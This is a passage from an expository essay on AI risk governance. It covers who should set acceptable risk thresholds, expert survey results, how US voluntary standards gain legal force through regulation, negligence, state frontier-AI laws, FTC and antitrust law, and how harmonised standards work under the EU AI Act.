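### Letting the public set the level

One compromise is for the public, through a legislature or regulator, to decide how much risk it will tolerate, and for experts to measure whether a model exceeds that limit. Ana and Ben would then both report a risk of 1 in 10,000, and neither would decide whether to release the model. American nuclear regulators did something similar when they consulted the public on their safety goals.

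Philosophers have found a difficulty in this arrangement, known as the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* credits Carl Hempel with the term. The best-known version of the argument comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953).

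Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand very strong evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements in their work as scientists. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom *Inductive Risk* quotes, wrote in 2009 that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

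Suppose a legislature forbids the release of any model that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a major epidemic. The evaluators' best estimate for a new model is 1 in 20,000, but they think the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000. The model passes if they use their best estimate and fails if they use the top of the range. Wrongly passing it could lead to an epidemic, and wrongly failing it could delay a vaccine, so the evaluators have to weigh these mistakes against each other, which is the kind of judgement the legislature thought it had kept for itself.

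Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's starting point, arguing that if accepting or rejecting a hypothesis requires value judgements of this kind, it isn't a scientist's job. On this view, the evaluators should report how likely each figure is and let someone else decide whether the model passes. Rudner's answer was that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

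Jeffrey's advice still seems useful for AI, because a public body learns much more from a range than from a pass mark. But evaluators who follow it still have to make some judgements, such as when to stop looking for jailbreaks, and a team that stops early will probably report a lower risk.

The compromise works better if the public authority also decides how sure the evaluators must be. It could require 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, and higher confidence for worse disasters. It would also have to say which harms count, and over what period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit the business year, but note that developing a biological weapon could take several years, so a 12-month period might miss that risk.

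The authority would also have to choose a baseline. For risks that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues think a limit should usually apply to the increase in risk a model causes. But if a company can include its competitors' expected models in the baseline, its own model will appear to add very little risk, and each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

The public therefore has much more to do than pick a number. Even if a public authority does all of this, experts still make many small judgements when they measure the risk. That is probably tolerable if they publish those judgements and someone outside the company can check them.

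### Whether the estimates are good enough

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Regulators use them in several dangerous industries. Under American aviation rules, for instance, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Some industries use two thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In the usual version, a company whose risk falls between the two must keep reducing it until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

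In 2024, AI companies didn't appear to have any clear limits on acceptable risk, according to Koessler and colleagues. Companies that had set thresholds based them on what a model can do, as OpenAI did with its Critical level for cyber capability. A capability threshold is easier to test, but it may correspond to very different amounts of danger in cybersecurity and biology. A risk threshold lets a company compare the two in the same unit, such as expected deaths. The company also has to say how much risk it will tolerate before it sees the results, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was acceptable.

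The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Companies also have a financial reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, dividing a biological attack into stages from idea to release, and having different people estimate each one. This makes it harder for one person to engineer the final answer. But errors can multiply across stages. If the assessors underestimate the chance of success at each of five stages by a factor of two, the combined estimate will be 32 times too low.

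Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend an indirect method. A company first chooses a risk threshold. It then works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and sets a capability threshold at the point where the risk would become too high. In practice, it relies mainly on the capability threshold. The company still needs the weak estimates to set that threshold. Koessler and colleagues accept this and say that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them.

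That seems right, and it means that a risk threshold can't yet do for AI what it does for aircraft. But a company that refuses to state an acceptable level of risk still accepts one whenever it releases a model. Stating that level lets other people see and dispute the value judgement, even if nobody can measure the risk accurately.

The best-known American standard doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It recommends that organisations define their "risk tolerances", but Koessler and colleagues found that it gives little guidance on how to do so. One developer could tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster and another only 1 in a million, and both could follow the framework. Leaving the limit open was reasonable because NIST wrote the framework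 for all kinds of organisations, and no single limit would suit both a hospital and a games company. That reasoning is less convincing for the handful of companies whose models could help cause mass harm.

The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless they took adequate precautions. But each company chooses its own thresholds. Lawmakers could define acceptable risk themselves, as the proposed FRONTIER Act does.

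### Who authorised the people making the rules

A company could choose a sensible limit and measure the risk honestly, and people could still ask who gave it the right to decide. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance can't settle that question. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to some power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully.

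Abiri's main evidence comes from social media. Platforms let far more people publish, but many users still resented that a few companies set the rules for public speech. Some platforms responded by copying government institutions. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions much as a court would and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary but can't justify Meta having so much power in the first place. He makes the same criticism of AI companies that write "constitutions" for their models.

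Abiri wants public institutions to help make the rules, companies to give reasons that ordinary people can understand, and anyone affected to have access to an impartial review. OpenAI falls short on impartial review because it hears appeals against its own decisions.

A company can reply that any supplier may choose what it sells. That is a fair defence of withholding something, as Anthropic did with autonomous weapons, but a poor defence of a release that endangers strangers. OpenAI's customers agreed to its terms, but most of the people who would suffer from a serious cyberattack did not. Abiri's objection therefore applies more to releasing a dangerous model than to restricting one, although a restriction can also harm outsiders if it leaves defenders without a tool they need.

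Abiri's definition also has a weakness, because it depends on what people believe. A trusted company could be legitimate in his sense while taking risks that the public would reject if it understood them. In a fuller account, legitimacy would also depend on whether the people affected had a real say. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the "most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, and elected governments clearly have a better claim than companies. But American voters can't authorise a risk on behalf of people in Kenya or Brazil, who could catch the same disease.

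### What AI experts say about who should decide

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to take part in their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* in autumn 2024, and 166 did. Most of those invited belonged to a network of policy experts that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The rest were AI researchers from outside the network. Among respondents who gave their details, 31% lived in the United States and about a fifth worked in the private sector.

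Participants rated statements such as "Thresholds should be set solely by AI companies" from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 people rated each statement about who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
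| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement about companies acting alone scored lowest of the 98 in the survey. Conflicts of interest are a likely reason. Participants agreed strongly that these conflicts could influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and almost as strongly that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). Critics also worry about industry influence on the committees that write Europe's AI standards.

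The panels in Schuett and colleagues' survey could include governments, companies, civil society and the people affected, as well as academics. The high score for panels is therefore evidence that the experts surveyed wanted to share the decision. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether independent experts should set thresholds alone, so we don't know how many would have preferred that. The term "panel" also leaves details unspecified, such as who picks the members and what happens when they disagree.

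Participants were more willing to let experts verify whether a system exceeds a threshold. They agreed that accredited third parties should do this (1.28), and gave lower scores to state bodies (0.89) and to companies assessing themselves (0.79). This resembles the compromise in which a wider group sets the limit and specialists measure systems against it.

The experts were less sure how to choose the limit. They mildly supported basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), but gave almost no support to using the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02). So they had no clear favourite among methods much like those Fischhoff and colleagues had compared more than 40 years earlier. They were also evenly balanced, with a mean of exactly zero, on whether the poor quality of risk estimates is a reason not to use thresholds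 as a strict rule for deployment.

The survey has some limits as evidence. It took place about two years before OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, and some participants may have changed their minds. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they were. Schuett also co-wrote the paper in favour of risk thresholds, so the two works aren't fully independent.

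The survey also can't show whom the public trusts. Schuett and colleagues ran an open consultation as well, but only 45 people took part, and they had chosen to answer a technical question on an OECD website. A representative poll could measure how many people trust companies, governments or independent experts. But people may trust experts to test a model without giving them permission to decide how many deaths are acceptable, so a poll would need to ask about the two separately. Even a large majority in one country couldn't consent on behalf of people elsewhere, and its support wouldn't show that the risk was fair to the minority who refused it.

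The experts wanted academics to have more input into thresholds (1.43) than the people most affected by the risks (1.04), and the general public to have the least (0.66). Some participants worried that ordinary people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask them to estimate the chance of an epidemic. But Ana and Ben had already agreed on that chance, and most people could understand the question that still divided them.

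## How voluntary standards gain legal force in the United States

In the United States, a private standard can come to bind people who never agreed to it. An agency can cite it in a regulation, a court can use it to judge whether someone was careless, and a state legislature can build a statute around it. Consumer-protection law is narrower and mostly holds a company to its own statements. Antitrust law instead limits what competitors may agree on when they write standards together, and it sometimes protects outsiders from the resulting standards.

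### Citing a private standard in a regulation

A federal agency can make a private standard part of its rules through incorporation by reference. If the Director of the Federal Register approves, the law treats the standard as if the agency had published it in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules. The agency must name the exact edition and explain how the people affected can get a copy. It must usually also propose the rule first and consider public comments.

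Federal agencies often give voluntary standards legal force by citing them in regulations. Emily Bremer, a legal scholar who studied the practice for a federal advisory agency, put the number of such citations at nearly 9,500 in the early 2010s.

In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress directed federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the White House budget office. Under that office's guidance, a consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests and hear appeals. A safety standard that five AI laboratories agreed on among themselves probably wouldn't qualify for the preference, though an agency could still choose to cite it.

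When a federal agency incorporates a private standard into a regulation, the standard binds everyone the regulation covers, whether or not they belong to the body that wrote the standard. However, the agency needs authority from Congress over the activity being regulated, and no federal statute gives an agency general power over the release of AI models. An agency therefore couldn't make every developer follow a private standard for jailbreak tests just by citing it.

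When an agency writes a private standard into a rule, it adopts only the edition the rule names. If the standards body later publishes a better one, the old edition remains law until the agency amends the rule. Some federal workplace-safety rules still cite editions from the 1960s. Ten standards from ASTM, a private body that writes technical standards for many industries, are another example. The 2018 International Building Code incorporates them, and Philadelphia and other places adopted that code as law. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), ASTM has since updated nine of the ten.

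A jailbreak test would be nearly worthless after eight years, though builders can tolerate a roofing test that old. A regulation could avoid this problem by always adopting the newest edition of a standard, but then a private body could change the law without any official's approval, which raises a constitutional problem under the private nondelegation doctrine.

### Who may read a standard that has become law

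Someone who never joined a standards body may have to buy its standards to find out what the law requires. ASTM funds its work by selling and licensing its standards, so it has sued organisations that post them for free.

One of them was Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that publishes legal materials. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that its non-commercial posting of incorporated standards was fair use, an exception to copyright. On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar view of a for-profit company, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supported free access in both cases.

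That company, UpCodes, lets anyone with a free account read building standards that have become law, and charges for extra tools such as bookmarks. The Third Circuit thought UpCodes had a different purpose from ASTM, because UpCodes shows people the law they have to obey, while ASTM writes standards to improve industry practice. UpCodes could copy whole documents, including parts that impose no duty, because readers may need them to understand the rest. The judges couldn't tell how much money ASTM was losing, partly because UpCodes mostly displays editions that ASTM has replaced.

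The ruling is preliminary and only denied ASTM an order to stop UpCodes while the lawsuit continues. The judges acknowledged that heavy losses might discourage ASTM from writing new standards. AI standards bodies that depend on selling their standards would face the same risk. If governments want outsiders to follow a private standard, they may eventually have to help pay for it.

### Custom as evidence of reasonable care

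In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard a storm warning on the radio and taken shelter. The *Hooper* and *Montrose* had no working receivers, and their owner could point out that most tug companies didn't supply them.

Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court in 1932, held that the tugs were unseaworthy without a reliable radio. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is reasonable. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must have the final say on what reasonable care requires.

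American courts apply the idea from *The T.J. Hooper*, a shipping case, to negligence in general. They treat industry custom and written standards as evidence of reasonable care. An injured person has a strong argument if the company ignored them, and the company has a good defence if it followed them, but neither is conclusive.

Doctors have traditionally received more deference. In malpractice cases, courts have usually asked whether the doctor did what competent doctors customarily do, so the profession largely sets its own legal standard. Washington's Supreme Court departed from this in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye doctors there customarily didn't test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but the court held two of them liable because the test was cheap and harmless. Few courts followed that decision, although courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would do, regardless of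 custom.

Courts would probably treat AI developers as Judge Learned Hand treated the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, where he held that following industry custom does not by itself prove reasonable care. Courts have mostly refused to recognise a separate tort of computer malpractice, and AI developers have no established profession whose standards a judge could defer to.

Suppose a developer releases a powerful model without testing it for misuse or adding filters. A criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's network, patients die, and their families sue the developer. The families' lawyers would point to the safety frameworks that other developers publish and to the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Replying that it never signed any commitment wouldn't help the developer.

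The developer would have better defences. Laboratories' policies differ so much that the families might struggle to prove a common practice. The developer could also argue that the criminal caused the deaths, or would have succeeded with another company's model. American courts can hold a defendant liable for failing to guard against a foreseeable crime, but the families would still have to show that better safeguards would probably have prevented this one. That would be especially hard if the developer had published the model's parameters and the criminal had altered them.

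Following the industry's practice would not guarantee protection from liability either. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < PL. If a filter costs $2 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by 1 in 1,000, it would prevent an average of $10 million in losses a year. A developer could be negligent for leaving it out even if none of its competitors used one.

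The formula makes the decision look more exact than it would be. A jury would need much the same estimates that are too unreliable to settle whether a company should release a model, and would make them after seeing the damage. It would also decide how much risk was acceptable, a choice that Ana and Ben could not leave to virologists. Negligence law leaves that choice to whichever judge or jury hears the case, which happens only after someone has been hurt.

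### Three states that require a safety framework

California, New York and Illinois now require the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. According to the legislative findings in New York's amended RAISE Act, the major developers had already made this an industry best practice, but not all of them disclosed enough to protect the public (New York State Senate, 2026).

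California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of the three. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws and finds that they share most of their structure. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains one and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

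The framework has to describe how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The laws draw on private standards mainly through this requirement, which is weak because a developer only has to describe its approach, and none of the three states names a standard it must adopt. A developer might satisfy the wording by explaining that it considered a standard and chose something else. New York's law is slightly stricter because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

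Developers also define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The laws define catastrophic risk, broadly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. But, like the NIST framework, they don't specify how likely such an incident must be before a developer must withhold a model.

The laws apply to developers whether or not they belong to a standards body. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring interprets the laws as covering any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the company is based. A handful of models exceeded the computing threshold when the firm wrote, but it cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

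Smaller companies have lighter duties. A developer with revenue of $400 million could train a frontier model without publishing a framework, but it would still have to publish basic information about the model, report serious safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company whose model stays below the computing threshold has none of these duties, even if the model is dangerous.

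New York's and Illinois's laws take effect later than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amendments on 27 March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as their effective date. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but its annual audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028.

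### The Illinois audit and what compliance earns

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to have a framework also begins in 2028, and from then on a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", so the legislature relies on an existing profession's standards. The developer then publishes the audit report, with redactions.

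The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and assesses the developer's internal controls. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer with a lax framework could pass by following it faithfully.

A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. The bill the Illinois Senate passed set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger sum is 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that must have a framework, so a single penalty is unlikely to deter a company that expects to earn much more by releasing a model early. Bad publicity from a critical audit may deter such a company more.

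The same bill left enforcement to the attorney general and gave victims no right to sue under it. It also preserved duties under other laws, so someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence. The developer couldn't end the case by proving it had followed its framework, and the plaintiff could probably use a breach of the framework as evidence of carelessness.

Illinois officials can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as another way to comply with the state's act if the federal safety requirements, including independent audits, are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document complies with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, and violates the act if it fails to meet them. Federal guidance is normally not binding, so a developer's declaration could make voluntary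 guidance legally binding on that developer alone.

In February 2026, an Illinois senator introduced a bill that would shield AI developers from liability for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements. This safe harbour would reward disclosure, but it would also remove ordinary negligence claims for the worst harms, even if the developer's protocol was poor and it followed the protocol carelessly.

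### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California approved two laws about the people who check AI systems. One of them, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for choosing IVOs and must consider existing standards from public and private bodies.

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO, and failing to follow a standard under the law doesn't by itself create liability. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to the ordinary negligence rule. A good audit gives a developer useful evidence, but a developer doesn't automatically lose for never having had an audit.

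AB 1405 applies to the auditors. It requires the state to open a public registry by 2029 and bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the AI audits it covers from 1 January 2029. Registered auditors must stay independent of the companies they examine and may not negotiate for a job with them during an audit, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Accountants with a California licence can be exempt from some of these rules because their profession already has a regulator and a code of conduct.

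AI auditors will have to register to do the work, so they can't avoid the new rules by refusing to join a professional body.

### Rewards for following a named framework

Texas and Colorado both named a standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers people who develop or deploy AI systems in the state, regardless of revenue or computing power. Among other things, it prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage crime or self-harm.

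In Texas, a company has a defence if it both finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. The defence refers to the latest version of the NIST profile, so Texas doesn't rely on old editions, and a federal agency can change what qualifies for protection.

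The defence gives outsiders a reason to adopt the framework but doesn't require them to. It is also of little use for most dangerous capabilities. A developer that carelessly releases a model able to attack power grids probably doesn't intend anyone to use it for crime, so the developer may not need the defence.

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required companies that used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies could have shown this by running a risk programme consistent with the NIST framework. The state repealed the act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to start, so it will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

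The replacement law focuses on transparency and consumer rights in automated decisions. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Neither Colorado law was about weapons or cyberattacks.

| Law | What it borrows | Whom it covers | What compliance earns | In force in December 2026? |
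|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The practice of publishing a framework | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | No shield from lawsuits | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | No general shield | No; starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus auditing standards | The same | Can comply through equivalent federal rules | No; starts January 2027, with framework and audit in 2028 |
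| California SB 813 | Existing standards for auditors | Auditors who seek designation | An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit | No; starts January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Accountants' professional rules | AI auditors | Permission to sell covered audits | No; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| Texas AI act | NIST's profile or a similar framework | Developers and deployers in Texas | A defence for violations found by internal review | Yes |
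| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | NIST's framework | Companies using AI for important decisions | A way to show reasonable care | No; repealed |

So only SB 53 and the Texas act were in force in December 2026. Congress could still displace some of the state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would bar states for three years from specifically regulating AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it would affect the three framework laws most.

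### When a company breaks its promise

Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, the commission looks for a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. Snapchat, for example, settled with the commission in 2014 after telling users that their messages would disappear, although recipients could save them fairly easily. No statute had required Snapchat to offer disappearing messages, but once it advertised them, it had to tell the truth about how they worked.

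A safety commitment could work the same way. If a laboratory tells customers that outside experts test every model for biological risks before release, and then skips the test, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities as voluntary, but the FTC could also treat a company's public acceptance of it as deceptive if the company then ignored it.

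The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. That should be easier to show for a bank that chose a model because of its security tests than for a student who wanted help with an essay. "We will test every model" is also a much clearer promise than "we aim to test our models where appropriate", and a company's lawyers will usually prefer the vaguer version. A company can also openly withdraw a promise before it changes what it does. The FTC could object if the announcement were misleading, but it couldn't use deception law to make the company keep a good policy forever.

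If a developer promises nothing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no false claim to challenge, even if that developer is more dangerous than one that published ten commitments and broke one. Deception law can therefore make it legally safer to promise nothing. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which doesn't require a promise, but it must then prove that a practice causes substantial injury to consumers, that they couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. Weighing injury against benefits reopens the dispute over acceptable risk.

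The state framework laws partly solve this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. California's SB 53 already does this, and New York and Illinois will do the same. All three states also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The states don't have to show that a consumer relied on the framework. But each company still writes its own framework, and it has an incentive to promise only what it already intends to do.

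### When competitors write the rules

Rivals who agree on a standard together can use it against a competitor. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted at least in part. Hydrolevel made a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the dominant manufacturer of such devices helped run the committee that interpreted the code. He and the committee's chairman arranged for the society to receive a question about the devices, and the chairman's answer suggested that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff then showed the answer to customers.

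The Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law, even though its leaders hadn't approved the scheme and the society gained nothing from it. The volunteers had acted with the society's apparent authority, and the Court thought liability would push the society to supervise them properly.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had tried to keep plastic pipes out of the National Electrical Code, a private code that many governments adopt. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they were trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a company with a financial stake in a private body's decision can, if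 it takes part in that decision, be liable for the standard's own effect on the market, before any government adopts it.

In both cases, the insiders' standard kept out a product that the injured company was trying to sell. A small AI developer could make a similar complaint if the largest laboratories wrote a security standard that only they could afford to meet and then persuaded cloud providers to refuse service to everyone else.

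A safety motive may not be enough to defend an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. Laboratories that agreed to slow down, or to keep the same profitable capability off the market, would meet the same objection if their only defence was that competition makes AI unsafe.

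Antitrust law generally leaves each company free to set its own limits, as OpenAI did with Astra. Companies can also lobby together for a law. Developing a common method for testing models is fairly safe under antitrust law if the process is open and each company remains free to decide what to release. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition. If a standards body notifies the government of its work in advance, a 2004 law reduces the damages it may face, but that law doesn't protect the companies that take part.

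The legal danger increases when the companies also agree on an acceptable level of risk. If five laboratories agree not to let their models write exploits for anyone without a professional certificate, they exclude some customers and may protect their own security businesses from competitors. They might still win in court by showing that the rule makes customers trust AI products enough to buy them, or that it is narrow and gives access to any qualified applicant. A lawyer would probably advise them to ask a legislature to impose the rule instead.

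SB 813 offers competing AI companies a more cautious way to work together. It requires California's working groups on standards to include safety experts and engineers from those companies, while a state agency makes the final decisions. In these groups, the companies can explain which tests work and which safeguards they think everyone should have to use. If they also agree to delay their next models by six months, the state's invitation probably won't protect them from antitrust liability.

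## Expert-written rules under the EU AI Act

In the United States, a private standard often exists for years before an agency or a court gives it legal weight. European lawmakers instead plan for standards when they write the law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves much of the detail to technical experts, as older European product-safety laws do. A different group of experts wrote a code of practice for developers of the most capable models, who can choose whether to sign it.

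### How the law and the standards fit together

The AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid. For a program that ranks CVs, for example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify how to measure it or how many good candidates the program may reject. The private bodies CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards that fill in such details. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has accepted, the authorities presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers.

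*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. The company can point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail. It still has to obey the law, and an authority can still show that it didn't.

A company doesn't have to join CEN to use a CEN standard. It can ignore the standard and prove in some other way that it complies with the Act, but this can be expensive. A company that sells face recognition, for example, may assess its own system if it applies the harmonised standards. Otherwise it must bring in an outside assessor. The Act therefore requires companies outside CEN to meet the goal but not to use the experts' method, whereas an American regulation that incorporates a standard by reference usually makes the method compulsory.

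### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by sending the standards bodies a request naming the legal provisions the standards should cover. It made its first AI request in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. Its experts mostly come through national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN.

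Each draft has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the law. The national bodies comment on the draft and vote on it, and the finished text goes to the Commission. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's record of legislation. The presumption of conformity applies only after the reference is published. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

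In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law to the experts but don't vote or write the standards. The Commission has relied on outside consultants to check standards in other fields, but it decided to use its own staff for AI.

### One standard so far

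The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025. Bisconti and Galisai explain why the standards are hard to write. The same model can give different answers to the same question, so testers must first agree on how much variation is acceptable. Developers also update their models after launch, so a test result may soon be out of date.

Another difficulty is that the acceptable error rate depends on what the system does. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation could be disastrous in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want general standards to describe the methods and sector-specific standards to set the limits. That seems sensible, but it leaves the sector committees with the harder job of deciding, for example, what rate of missed diagnoses is acceptable.

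To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let delayed AI standards skip the final vote if the national bodies had already approved the draft. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, lawmakers then postponed the related duties in the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, to allow time to finish the standards. The rules for uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI safety components in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

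The Commission announced the first reference on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its work up to the required level. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following it brings a presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management rules in Article 17. The company with the CV program could use the standard to show that its procedures are sound, but would still have to prove that its rankings are accurate enough.

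Some delay may be useful. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that companies and regulators learn what a vague legal duty means by trying to apply it, and that fixing the rules too early would cut this learning short. But the people a high-risk system might harm have to wait for protection.

### Two court rulings

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed rock from a local supplier. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floors, and the builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs. A harmonised standard described how such rock should perform, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the EU court had the power to interpret a document written by a private body.

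In 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the harmonised standard. It held that the standard was part of EU law, because a company that followed it gained a legal advantage once the Commission had published a reference to it. The Irish court could still decide for itself whether the supplier had broken the sales contract. The ruling didn't settle whether judges may also strike down a harmonised standard.

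The Court relied partly on the Commission's supervision of the process, which made it harder for the Commission to treat the standards as the work of others. The Commission says it has since revised its template for requesting standards, produced guidance for the officials who check them, and moved references to the standards into the legislation section of the Official Journal.

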